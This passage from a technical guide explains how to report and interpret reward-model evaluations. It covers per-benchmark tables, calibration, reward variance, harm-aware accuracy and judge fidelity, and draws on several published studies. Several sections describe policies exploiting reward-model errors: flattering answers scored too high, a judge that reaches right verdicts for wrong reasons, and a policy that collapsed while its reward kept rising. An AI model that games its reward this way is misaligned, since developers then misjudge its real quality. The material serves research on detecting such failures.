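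For a scalar reward model that compares pairs, the correction is even simpler. Swapping the two responses must turn a probability of 0.7 into 0.3, so b has to be zero, and the developer only has to multiply every score difference by a. If a is 0.5, a score difference of 3 gives a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.95, and accuracy stays the same.

The developer should take the labels for this fit from the development set, and should use the same labels and method to calibrate the model from before training, unless that model has a random head. If the developer calibrates only the trained model, an improvement in calibration might come entirely from the correction.

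## Reading and reporting results set by set

A developer who tests a reward model on five evaluation sets before and after training has five gains to report, each with its own interval. Many papers and leaderboards average such results into one number, which makes models easier to rank but can hide most of what training did.

### How an average hides gains and losses

How much a gain on one set raises the average depends on how the sets are weighted. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and only 102 of them belong to Ties. The official score is a plain average of the six domain scores, so if training raises the Ties score by 10 points and changes nothing else, the official score rises by 10/6, or 1.7 points. An average that counts every prompt equally rises by 10 × 102/1,865, or 0.5 points. The same gain on Focus, which has 495 prompts, would also raise the official score by 1.7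 points, but it would raise the average over prompts by 2.7 points. Both weightings are valid, but neither was designed for a particular product.

A more serious problem is that gains and losses cancel. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct for one or more passes (epochs) over the same preference data. The second pass had these effects on RewardBench 2:

| Domain | One epoch | Two epochs | Change |
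|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 73.3 | 69.1 | −4.2 |
| Precise instruction following | 38.1 | 31.9 | −6.2 |
| Math | 70.5 | 64.5 | −6.0 |
| Safety | 88.0 | 78.4 | −9.6 |
| Focus | 63.2 | 76.0 | +12.8 |
| Ties | 47.5 | 62.4 | +14.9 |
| Plain average of domains | 63.4 | 63.7 | +0.3 |

Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that the second epoch did almost nothing. In fact it made the model much better at spotting answers that stray from the prompt and much worse at judging safety. Counting every prompt equally turns the gain of 0.3 points into a loss of 0.3, so the weights even decide whether the model improved. (The column headings in the published table are out of order, but some of the same rows appear with the right headings elsewhere in the paper.)

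### What the training data and the starting model changed

The other training runs by Malik and colleagues show where such differences come from. They trained five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each of two collections of preference data. The Tulu collection has about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork collection has about 80,000 pairs selected from public datasets. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the five models, using the best run for each combination:

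| Domain | Trained on Tulu data | Trained on Skywork data |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 69.1–75.4 | 60.2–63.2 |
| Precise instruction following | 31.9–45.0 | 31.9–39.4 |
| Math | 61.7–64.5 | 57.9–71.6 |
| Safety | 78.4–86.7 | 83.6–92.0 |
| Focus | 71.3–76.2 | 83.4–93.7 |
| Ties | 49.1–69.1 | 56.0–71.1 |
| Plain average of domains | 62.0–69.4 | 64.5–70.5 |

The two collections produced similar averages, but the ranges of scores for Factuality and Focus do not overlap. All five models scored 8 to 13 points higher on Factuality after training on Tulu data than on Skywork data, but lower on Focus and Safety. Training on both collections gave the highest average for every starting model, though not the highest score in every domain. The Qwen model, for example, scored 83.6 on Safety with Skywork data alone and 79.8 with both.

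Math seemed to depend more on the starting model. Qwen's reward model scored 71.6 whether it trained on Skywork data alone or on both collections, higher than two 70-billion-parameter models trained on both (67.8 and 69.9). The researchers conclude that the starting model overwhelmingly determines performance in some domains. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about the effect of training data, because Qwen scored only 64.5 with Tulu data alone, barely ahead of the others, and the margin of error on 183 math prompts is more than 6 points.

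The starting model's training also affected the scores. With both collections, a reward model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64.9, while one built on the version trained to follow instructions averaged 72.8.

A second epoch raised the average score by 0.3 to 3.5 points in four of the five settings tested and lowered it in the setting with the highest learning rate. In all three settings with the middle learning rate, Focus rose by 11 to 13 points and Ties by 4 to 15, while precise instruction following fell by 2 to 6. Safety rose in one of these three settings and fell in the other two, so the average is a poor guide for a developer who cares mainly about safety. A third epoch never produced the best average.

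### A table for reporting results

A developer can avoid these problems by giving each set its own row. The figures below are invented. They describe a generative reward model that the developer first tested as a zero-shot judge:

| Set | Items | Label source | Chance level | Label ceiling | Before | After | Gain in points (95% paired interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own test set | 2,000 pairs | One trained annotator | 50% | 73–84% | 64.0% | 71.0% | +7.0 (5.0 to 9.0) |
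| Responses from the new policy | 600 pairs | Majority of three annotators | 50% | 73–93% | 60.0% | 63.0% | +3.0 (−0.6 to 6.6) |
| RewardBench 2, Factuality | 475 prompts | Agreement of two language models | 25% | Not measured | 58.1% | 63.2% | +5.1 (1.3 to 8.9) |
| RewardBench 2, Safety | 450 prompts | Written criteria and a manual check | 25% | Not measured | 84.0% | 78.0% | −6.0 (−9.4 to −2.6) |
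| PPE human preference | 16,038 pairs | Users' votes | 50% | Not measured | 60.2% | 60.4% | +0.2 (−0.4 to 0.8) |

The chance level matters because the model gets about 63% right on both the policy's responses and Factuality, but guessing would get 50% on the policy's responses and 25% on Factuality. The label ceiling, the highest accuracy the labels allow, shows how much room is left for improvement. On the developer's own test set, the trained model is 2 to 13 points below that ceiling, so another large gain may be impossible. The table should include a note wherever nobody has measured the ceiling.

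Accuracy on each set measures how often the reward model agrees with the source of that set's labels. A gain on Factuality means closer agreement with factuality labels from two language models, while a gain on PPE would mean closer agreement with users' preferences.

If readers also need an average, the developer can add one below the table and list its weights, chosen before training to reflect the intended use.

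### Interpreting four patterns

When accuracy rises on every set, the developer can claim a general improvement, provided the sets don't share a flaw. Fewer unreadable verdicts or a stronger preference for long answers could also raise accuracy on every set, so the developer should rule these out first.

If a reward model improves only on the developer's own test set, it has usually learned something specific to that data, such as the annotators' guidelines or an artefact. That may be enough for a company that will only use the model to score replies from its own customer-service assistant, but the company should not claim that the model judges better in general.

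Readers can also easily see this pattern where it does not exist. The table, for example, does not show that training helped less on the new policy's responses than on the developer's own test set. The gain on the test set is clearly above zero and the gain on the policy's responses is not, but the difference between the two gains is 4.0 points, with an interval of plus or minus 4.1, which includes zero.

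A gain on one set with a loss on another, as on Factuality and Safety here, can be a real trade-off or chance. When there is no true change, a 95% interval still excludes zero about once in 20 tests. With ten independent sets and no true change on any of them, the chance of at least one false gain or loss is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of sets. With five sets, this gives 99% intervals, which extend 2.58 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. The interval for the loss on Safety is then 6.0 ± 4.5 points, which still excludes zero, and the interval for the gain on Factuality only just excludes it.

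The developer should next read the safety prompts that the reward model got right before training and wrong after. The training data may have favored helpful answers to requests where the benchmark counts refusal as correct. If so, more of the same data would lower safety accuracy further. The acceptable drop depends on the product, and the developer should set that limit before seeing the results.

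If accuracy does not change on any set, the model may already have been near the label ceiling, the training labels may have been too noisy, or the training may have failed. For a scalar model with a new head, the training loss can help distinguish these causes. If the loss is still near 0.693, its value when both responses in a pair get equal scores, the model has probably learned nothing even about its training pairs.

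The interval for PPE is narrow enough to rule out a gain of one point or more, whereas the interval from a set of a few hundred pairs would be too wide. Many individual verdicts can change even when accuracy barely changes. If 15% of the verdicts on PPE changed, about 1,200 pairs went from wrong to right and almost as many from right to wrong, and the developer should find out what kinds of pairs they were.

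### The table in *Llama 2*

*Llama 2* set an early example of this kind of reporting in 2023. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two aims can conflict. It tested both on its own held-out data and on public sets, together with two public reward models and GPT-4 as a zero-shot judge:

| Set | Helpfulness model | Safety model | Open Assistant | SteamSHP-XL | GPT-4 |
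|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta helpfulness | 63.2% | 56.2% | 53.8% | 52.8% | 58.6% |
| Meta safety | 62.8% | 64.5% | 53.4% | 43.8% | 58.1% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 72.0% | 55.4% | 67.7% | 66.8% | not reported |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 71.0% | 74.7% | 68.4% | 34.2% | not reported |
| OpenAI summaries | 75.5% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 54.7% | not reported |
| Stanford SHP (Reddit answers) | 80.0% | 65.2% | 55.0% | 75.7% | not reported |

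The helpfulness model averages about 6 points higher than the safety model across the six sets, so a developer who chose by that average would discard the model that was better on both safety sets. A single good result can also be misleading. SteamSHP-XL reached 75.7% on the Reddit answers but only 34.2% on harmlessness, where it usually preferred the response that people had judged more harmful.

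The table has no intervals, label ceilings or accuracies from before training, all of which a reader would now want. Meta also trained its models on public preference data from some of the same sources as the lower rows, so those rows do not test the models on completely unfamiliar data.

### A compact recent example

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, needed a reward model to help rank 18 language models. They first checked how often two candidates agreed with people on the same held-out pairs, leaving out ties. One was a private model from LM Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, and the other was the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B:

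| Domain | Pairs | LM Arena's model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The table names the domains, gives the number of pairs and compares both models on the same pairs, so readers can estimate the uncertainty themselves. LM Arena's model is clearly ahead on coding, mathematics and everyday requests. On other expert knowledge, it leads by 6 points with an unpaired margin of error of about 9 points, so the claim that it is substantially better in every domain is too strong. The public model's 57.3% on coding is barely distinguishable from guessing.

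The table would be more useful with paired intervals, label ceilings and the untrained models' accuracies. The comparison may also favour LM Arena's model, which had been trained on more than five million human preference pairs. The test prompts came from LM Arena's website, so they probably resemble that model's training data more closely than Skywork's.

### Why more training helps on some sets and not others

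Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, studied how results on different kinds of sets change as training grows. They built about 15 million preference pairs from votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They then measured the loss on 12 test sets of three kinds:

| Kind of set | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
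|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: attractive responses with errors, or off the topic | Loss fell with more data | Loss fell | Loss fell |
| Objective: right and wrong answers in code, mathematics and other subjects | No set improved | Some sets improved slightly, some got worse | All six sets improved |
| Subjective: preferences of users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No lasting fall | No lasting fall | No lasting fall |

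An average over the 12 sets would mislead someone training a small model to judge code, or a model of any size to predict users' tastes, by suggesting that more data helps a little. The researchers measured loss, however, which also rises when a model becomes overconfident, so the flat results on subjective sets do not prove that accuracy stopped improving.

Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains part of the pattern. On held-out StackExchange pairs, the model quickly reached 82% accuracy when the chosen response was longer, but started at 57% when it was shorter. Accuracy then rose steadily on the pairs with shorter chosen responses and stayed about the same on the others. The model was learning to rely less on length, which would lower its accuracy on any test whose labels favour long answers.

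To check this, the researchers fitted a correction for length, lists, headings and bold text. After the correction, the largest model did better than the mid-sized one on users' and trained annotators' preferences, though still slightly worse on GPT-4's. More training data still brought no improvement on the subjective sets. Style therefore explains some of the difference between models, but not why the extra data didn't help.

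The StackExchange training was more useful as preparation for a second round on ordinary preference data. The researchers trained the 72-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2, with about 7,000 pairs, and on RLHFlow, with about 800,000. These are some of the style-corrected accuracies:

| Test set | HelpSteer2, without → with StackExchange training | RLHFlow, without → with StackExchange training |
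|---|---|---|
| Code, from PPE | 70.5% → 78.8% | 82.3% → 82.4% |
| Attractive wrong answers, from OffsetBias | 83.1% → 89.8% | 87.9% → 87.5% |
| Users' preferences, from PPE | 64.8% → 66.7% | 68.1% → 68.9% |
| Mathematics, from RM-Bench | 72.8% → 77.7% | 87.8% → 86.2% |

The extra training helped most when there was little other data. With RLHFlow it made almost no difference on code and lowered accuracy on mathematics. The published table lists the first gain on code as 11.72%, which is a relative increase equal to 8.3 percentage points. A reader who mixed up the two would overstate the improvement by more than 3 points, so gains in a results table should always be labelled as relative or in percentage points.

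### When the same score hides different reward models

Even a separate score for each benchmark can be too coarse. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026), Li, Fan and colleagues trained reward models for text about images without any human preference labels. They took captions from the web and altered a detail, such as changing a red fence to a blue one. The original caption served as the chosen response and the altered one as the rejected response. In most experiments they left the underlying vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, unchanged and trained only a small linear head.

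One early experiment used a caption from a different image as the rejected response and trained the whole model. The model reached 99% accuracy on this task but only 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the 56.3% listed for the untrained model. The difference is too small to show that training did harm, but training brought no overall benefit. The task was too easy because a model can reject a caption about a different image just by recognising the topic, which does not help it choose between a right and a wrong description of the same image. The researchers also found that this training made the model rely more on length and style.

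The benchmark also barely distinguished between settings for tuning the small head. The researchers tried 540 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and a setting that scales the score differences. All of them reached at least 99.5% on pairs like the training pairs, and choosing among them changed the benchmark score by only 0.03 percentage points. Reading the model's representation from a middle layer instead of the last one added 5.8 points on the benchmark categories that the researchers considered most informative. They had chosen the layer using this same benchmark, so they treated the benchmark as a development set.

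They then trained two heads on separate parts of the altered captions. One part contained edits that CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image, could detect easily, and the other contained edits that it could not. The heads had almost the same accuracy on those categories of Multimodal RewardBench but differed on another benchmark:

| Test | One head | The other head |
|---|---|---|
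| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7% | 60.3% |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4% | 56.8% |

Hallucination here means describing something that is not in the image. The gap of 6.4 points on the 749 hallucination pairs is probably more than chance, while the gap on the 317 reasoning pairs could be noise. The cause is less certain, but the two heads may differ partly because they learned from edits in different places. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, so it could not detect the edits that came later.

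A single category could also reverse a ranking. On Multimodal RewardBench overall, the head on the 2-billion-parameter model scored 70.8% and the head on the 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.9%. Most of the difference came from a safety category where the smaller model scored 99.8% and the larger 18.7%, scores that length largely determined. On the five categories that the researchers considered informative, the larger model scored 65.8% and the smaller 60.2%.

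In the last experiment, Li and colleagues trained a head on the outputs of the models whose answers it would later rank. Automatic checks labelled these outputs as right or wrong, which gave 3,462 pairs. The new head's accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, compared with 67.9% for the head it replaced. On the hallucination part, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 68.8%. The new head scored slightly higher on the reasoning part of a third benchmark, MMRB2 (53.9% compared with 53.3%), although the abstract says that it scored lower on every reward benchmark.

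Yet the new head was better at choosing captions. When it picked the best of 16, about 32% of the chosen captions mentioned an object that was not in the image, compared with 37% when the models wrote their most likely caption. This is a reduction of 5.1 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). When trained without any pairs from one of the two captioning tasks, the head still reduced the rate on that task by 4.1 points.

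The training pairs help to explain the mixed results. About 70% of them compared right and wrong answers to questions, so the head had less chance to learn what other parts of VL-RewardBench test. All the pairs came from the models the head would later judge, while the benchmark uses responses from other models. The same automatic check for absent objects labelled the caption pairs and measured the improvement in captions. The improvement therefore shows that the chosen captions mentioned fewer absent objects, but not that they were more accurate in other ways or equally informative.

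## What held-out accuracy says about the model trained with the reward

Developers measure held-out accuracy to predict whether a reward model will improve another model's responses, but the prediction is sometimes wrong. For example, the multimodal head that Li and colleagues retrained scored lower on a reward benchmark but picked better captions. To find out how closely accuracy and improvement are related, researchers have used many reward models to select responses or train policies and compared the results with the reward models' accuracy.

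### Why guiding a policy differs from ranking fixed pairs

Held-out accuracy is measured on a fixed set of responses, but the policy generates new ones as it trains. Training makes high-scoring kinds of response more common, including those that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

Suppose a reward model overrates any answer that opens with a compliment to the user, and 1% of responses do. Only about 2% of held-out pairs contain such an answer, so the fault can lower accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points. If the reward model picks the best of 16 responses, about 15% of the sets it chooses from contain at least one such answer, and it could pick the flattering answer in all of them. Reinforcement learning could make nearly every response flattering. Developers usually penalise the policy for moving far from its starting point, which limits the damage but does not correct the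 reward model's error.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed how rewards change a simplified policy. Each response y has a logit, a number that determines how likely the policy is to write it. In the simplest case, where the responses have no features in common, policy-gradient training (the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models) changes the logit at the rate

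π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the response's current probability, r(y) is its reward, and the average is over the policy's own responses to the prompt. A response's logit therefore rises only if its reward beats the policy's average, and it rises faster if the response is already likely. Pairwise accuracy ignores the policy's probabilities, its average reward and the size of the score differences.

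### What accuracy should predict for best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged, so accuracy should predict its results fairly well. A simple model shows how. Suppose the quality of a policy's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution, and the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. If the reward model orders a share a of random pairs correctly, its scores correlate with quality at sin(π(a − ½)), where π is now the number 3.14. Picking the best of 16 raises average quality by 1.77 times that correlation, measured in standard deviations of quality:

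| Pairwise accuracy | Gain from best-of-16, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.55 |
| 70% | 1.04 |
| 80% | 1.43 |
| 90% | 1.68 |
| 100% | 1.77 |

The same 10-point improvement in accuracy is worth about twice as much between 60% and 70% as between 80% and 90%.

The model also shows why high scores exaggerate quality. At 75% accuracy, quality and error vary equally. The top-scoring response of 16 is then, on average, 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical response, but its score is 2.5 higher, with error making up the difference. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses this effect, called regressional Goodhart, to explain why accuracy only weakly predicted the results of policy training in its experiments. Reward models with similar accuracy can make different kinds of error, and optimisation may exploit some kinds much more than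 others.

### Evidence that accuracy helps

The strongest evidence that held-out accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness comes from RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak language model, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning, knowledge, chat and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then picked one response per prompt. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average test scores of the responses they picked.

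The Factuality domain had the highest correlation, and the Math domain predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well. Focus and Ties were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests required the skills they measure.

The weak generator is one of two features of the experiment that favour a high correlation. When Malik and colleagues tried stronger generators, more of the 16 responses were correct, so it mattered less which one a reward model picked. A developer with a strong policy can therefore expect accuracy to be less predictive on tests that the policy nearly always passes.

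The second is the wide range of reward models. Across the 17 with published individual results, RewardBench 2 scores correlate with best-of-16 results at 0.91. Excluding the three models trained on flipped labels lowers the correlation to 0.65.

Frick and colleagues tested PPE against human judgments of trained policies. Starting from one language model, they trained a separate policy on the data each reward model chose, then had Chatbot Arena users compare the policies' answers. Of the measures they tried, accuracy on human preference pairs best predicted how well users rated the policies.

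However, Frick and colleagues trained the policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed collection of chosen and rejected responses. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-Align* that this limits what the result shows about reinforcement learning. A policy trained with DPO does not receive scores for the new responses it learns to write, so it has less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

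### Seventeen reinforcement learning runs

Malik and colleagues also used the 17 reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. All the runs started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version of the same model trained with DPO averaged 60.3. The results fall into four groups:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
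|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, with training prompts like the policy's | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first group, a difference of almost 19 points on RewardBench 2 had no clear effect on the policy. The lowest-scoring reward model, at 49.8, produced a policy that averaged 60.2, while the highest-scoring one produced a policy that averaged 59.8.

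The three reward models based on Llama had the highest RewardBench 2 scores but hardly improved the policy. Across all 17 models, RewardBench 2 scores correlate at 0.72 with the PPO results. When the three flipped-label models are excluded, the correlation among the remaining 14 is −0.72, and a developer who picked the highest scorer would have gotten the worst policy in that group.

The cause is unclear. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in later training, so even closely related models can be a poor match. The Llama-based reward models were the best at picking from 16 responses by the policy's starting version, which suggests that they could judge its original responses well. The problem may therefore have begun only as training changed those responses. The gap remained when the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting policy,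 but three such reward models and one starting policy are too little evidence for a general rule.

Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint for each reward model, over a variety of settings. This is reasonable for a developer who monitors training and stops in time. But a policy that improved and then collapsed could get the same score as one that stayed good, so the similar results in the first group do not show that those reward models were equally safe to optimise.

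### Why score differences matter: reward variance

A reward model can order every pair correctly and still work poorly for training if its scores are almost equal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this through reward variance, which measures how much the scores vary among a policy's own responses to one prompt. When the variance is low, no response scores much above the average, so each update changes the policy very little.

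Suppose a policy writes three responses, A, B and C, with equal probability:

| | True quality | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Response B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Response C | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |
| Pairwise accuracy | | 100% | 67% |
| Reward variance | | 0.0003 | 0.19 |
| Initial rate of improvement in true quality | | 0.002 | 0.044 |

The last row follows from the formula for the logits. Reward model 2 wrongly ranks C above B, but it scores A, the best response, much higher than either. At the start of training, it therefore improves the policy 20 times as fast as reward model 1.

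Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model might clearly separate a weak policy's responses but give nearly the same score to all of a strong policy's responses. A single accuracy figure therefore cannot show how well a reward model will work with every policy.

Some training methods reduce this problem. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the average reward for each prompt, then divides by the standard deviation. Only the relative sizes of the differences would then count, so reward model 1 would improve the policy about a third faster than reward model 2. But GRPO also enlarges tiny differences that are only noise. The developer should therefore know how the policy's training rescales rewards before rejecting a reward model for low variance.

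### Accuracy that ignores harmless errors

Shang and colleagues, including Razin, used the logit formula to determine which reward errors are harmful. Scoring a bad response too high can mislead the policy. An error has little effect if the policy almost never writes the response. It also usually has little effect if the response scores below the policy's average, because training makes that response rarer anyway.

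Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre response (true reward 0.8) 30% of the time, the best response (reward 1) 1% of the time, and bad responses (reward −1) the rest of the time. The average reward is then −0.44. The logit of the mediocre response rises at a rate of 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37, while the logit of the best response rises at only 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014. The policy may settle on the mediocre response and take a very long time to leave it. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre response −1 would prevent this.

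The researchers turned part of this analysis into a measure called harm-aware accuracy. A pair counts as wrong only if the rejected response scores at least as high as both the chosen response and the policy's average for that prompt. If the average is 0.5, a pair with scores of 0.1 for the chosen response and 0.3 for the rejected one counts as correct, because training would discourage both. A pair with scores of 0.6 and 0.9 still counts as wrong. The evaluator has to sample and score some of the policy's responses, which takes much less computing than training the policy.

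Shang and colleagues tested the measure by training four small language models (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of 13 reward models, running each combination three times. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of people to measure true quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with that improvement never reached 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

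With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 is compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the experiment cannot show precisely how much better the new measure is. The measure can also be too lenient. If the held-out responses come from models much weaker than the policy, nearly all of them may score below the policy's average, and then nearly every pair counts as correct. Harm-aware accuracy is most useful when the held-out responses are similar in quality to the policy's own, and the developer should report it alongside ordinary accuracy.

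### Two judges with the same accuracy

For generative reward models, Lai and colleagues found a clear case in which accuracy failed to predict the outcome. They compared Qwen3-14B, a general language model used as a zero-shot judge, with RRM-32B, a model trained specifically to judge. The two were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks:

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
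| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, split into pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE human preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, PPE human preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Each judge was then used to train a Qwen3-8B policy in the same way. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following. The policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, which a developer watching only the reward would have missed.

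Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to what they call spurious correctness, where a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, when someone says their presentation went badly, a judge might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained with that judge could learn to write bullet points instead of being sympathetic.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not rule out others. The two judges differ in size and training, and Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy. The PPO runs by Malik and colleagues suggest that sharing a model family could matter on its own.

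### Scoring the reasons as well as the verdict

To measure unsound reasoning, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether a judge's explanation identified the same decisive points. Their fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which the judge's verdict is correct and its reasons are sound. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B's verdict is correct for 74.7% of pairs, and its reasons are sound for 41% of those, so its fidelity score is 30.6%.

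They also trained judges in two ways. One rewarded any correct verdict, while the other required matching reasons too. They then used each judge to train the same policy, which had averaged 53.9 before training:

| Judge | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 pairs | Fidelity score | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 82.7% | 62.4% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 89.2% | 66.1% | 57.6 |
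| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 89.8% | 70.3% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 87.9% | 70.2% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 88.1% | 62.5% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 92.0% | 78.5% | 61.7 |

Training the 8B judge on verdicts alone raised its accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, but the policy's average score fell by half a point, a drop small enough to be chance. A developer who compared only the judge's accuracy before and after training would have expected the policy to improve clearly.

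The researchers report that accuracy correlated with policy results at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, while the fidelity score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. These correlations cover only a few judges, including RRM-32B. They look quite different for the six judges in the table, without RRM-32B:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, six judges | Fidelity score, published | Fidelity score, six judges |
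|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE human preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The fidelity score still does better on all three benchmarks, but much of its apparent advantage comes from one collapsed policy. Detecting a judge that would cause a collapse is valuable, but one example is too few to show how reliably the score does this.

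The fidelity score also depends on what Gemini 3 Pro treats as a good reason. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could reach the same verdict for a different but valid reason. They argue that this is rare, since other strong models usually agree with Gemini's explanations.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) split annotators' written explanations into separate points and measured what share of these a judge also found. In one pair of responses, people preferred the advertising slogans that named the product and kept to a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right response, but o3 found three of the four human points, while o3-mini found none and praised the emoji and layout instead.

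Training a judge on verdicts alone lowered its overlap with human reasons from 25% to 21%, while training it on verdicts and reasons raised the overlap to 37%. The researchers used both trained judges to improve the same policy, which they evaluated on Arena Hard v2, a test of difficult requests and creative writing:

| Policy | Difficult requests | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.6% | 41.1% |
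| With the judge trained on verdicts | 19.1% | 62.0% |
| With the judge trained on verdicts and reasons | 21.2% | 69.1% |

The 7-point advantage in creative writing is well outside the reported margins of error, but the 2-point advantage on difficult requests is not. The judge trained on reasons was also the more accurate one, scoring 82.0% on JudgeBench compared with 75.7% for the other. A developer who chose by accuracy would have picked the same judge, so the result does not show that the accuracy test missed something.

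Checking a reward model's reasons requires a generative model that explains its verdicts, so it does not help with an ordinary scalar reward model. Even a good explanation does not prove that the model reached its verdict by that reasoning.

### Correlation tests for personal preferences

Ma and colleagues claim that accuracy on Personalized RewardBench strongly predicts how well a reward model will guide a policy. They used six scalar reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO, both with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. A larger language model then judged whether the responses met each user's criteria. The table gives the rank correlations between the six models' benchmark accuracy and these results, along with those for two older sets of personal preferences:

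| Set | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Chatbot Arena, personalised | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM, personalised | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The new benchmark does better in both tests, but with only six reward models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The researchers argue that their rankings are robust because they measured each model's accuracy on hundreds of pairs per subject. Using that many pairs makes each accuracy more precise, but the correlation is still calculated from six reward models.

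On another measure, which gives more weight to ranking the best models correctly, the benchmark scored 0.92 and 0.93, compared with 0.66 to 0.70 for the older sets. But the benchmark had an advantage in all these comparisons, because the policies answered its questions and the judge used its criteria. The results support testing reward models on the kind of request the policy will receive, but they do not establish that this benchmark can identify the best reward model for training.

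### Necessary but not sufficient

Malik and colleagues argue that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good policy training. The worst of their flipped-label reward models reduced the policy's average score from 54.1 to 38.0, and PrivacyAlign's untrained judges also made policies worse. A developer can therefore use held-out accuracy to reject bad reward models before paying for policy training.

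The necessary accuracy may be fairly low, though. In the PPO runs, a RewardBench 2 score of about 50 was enough if the reward model matched the policy. Above that level, the match mattered more than another 10 or 15 points. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. Developers can then apply the recipe to a model from the policy's own lineage, using prompts like those the policy will train on.

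### A small check with the actual policy

Before using a new reward model to train a policy, the developer can test it on that policy's own responses:

1. **Sample responses.** Choose about 300 prompts like those planned for policy training, none of which either reward model has trained on. Have the policy write 16 responses to each.
2. **Compare the picks.** Let the old and new reward models each pick their favourite response to every prompt. Where they differ, have people compare the two picks without knowing which reward model chose which.
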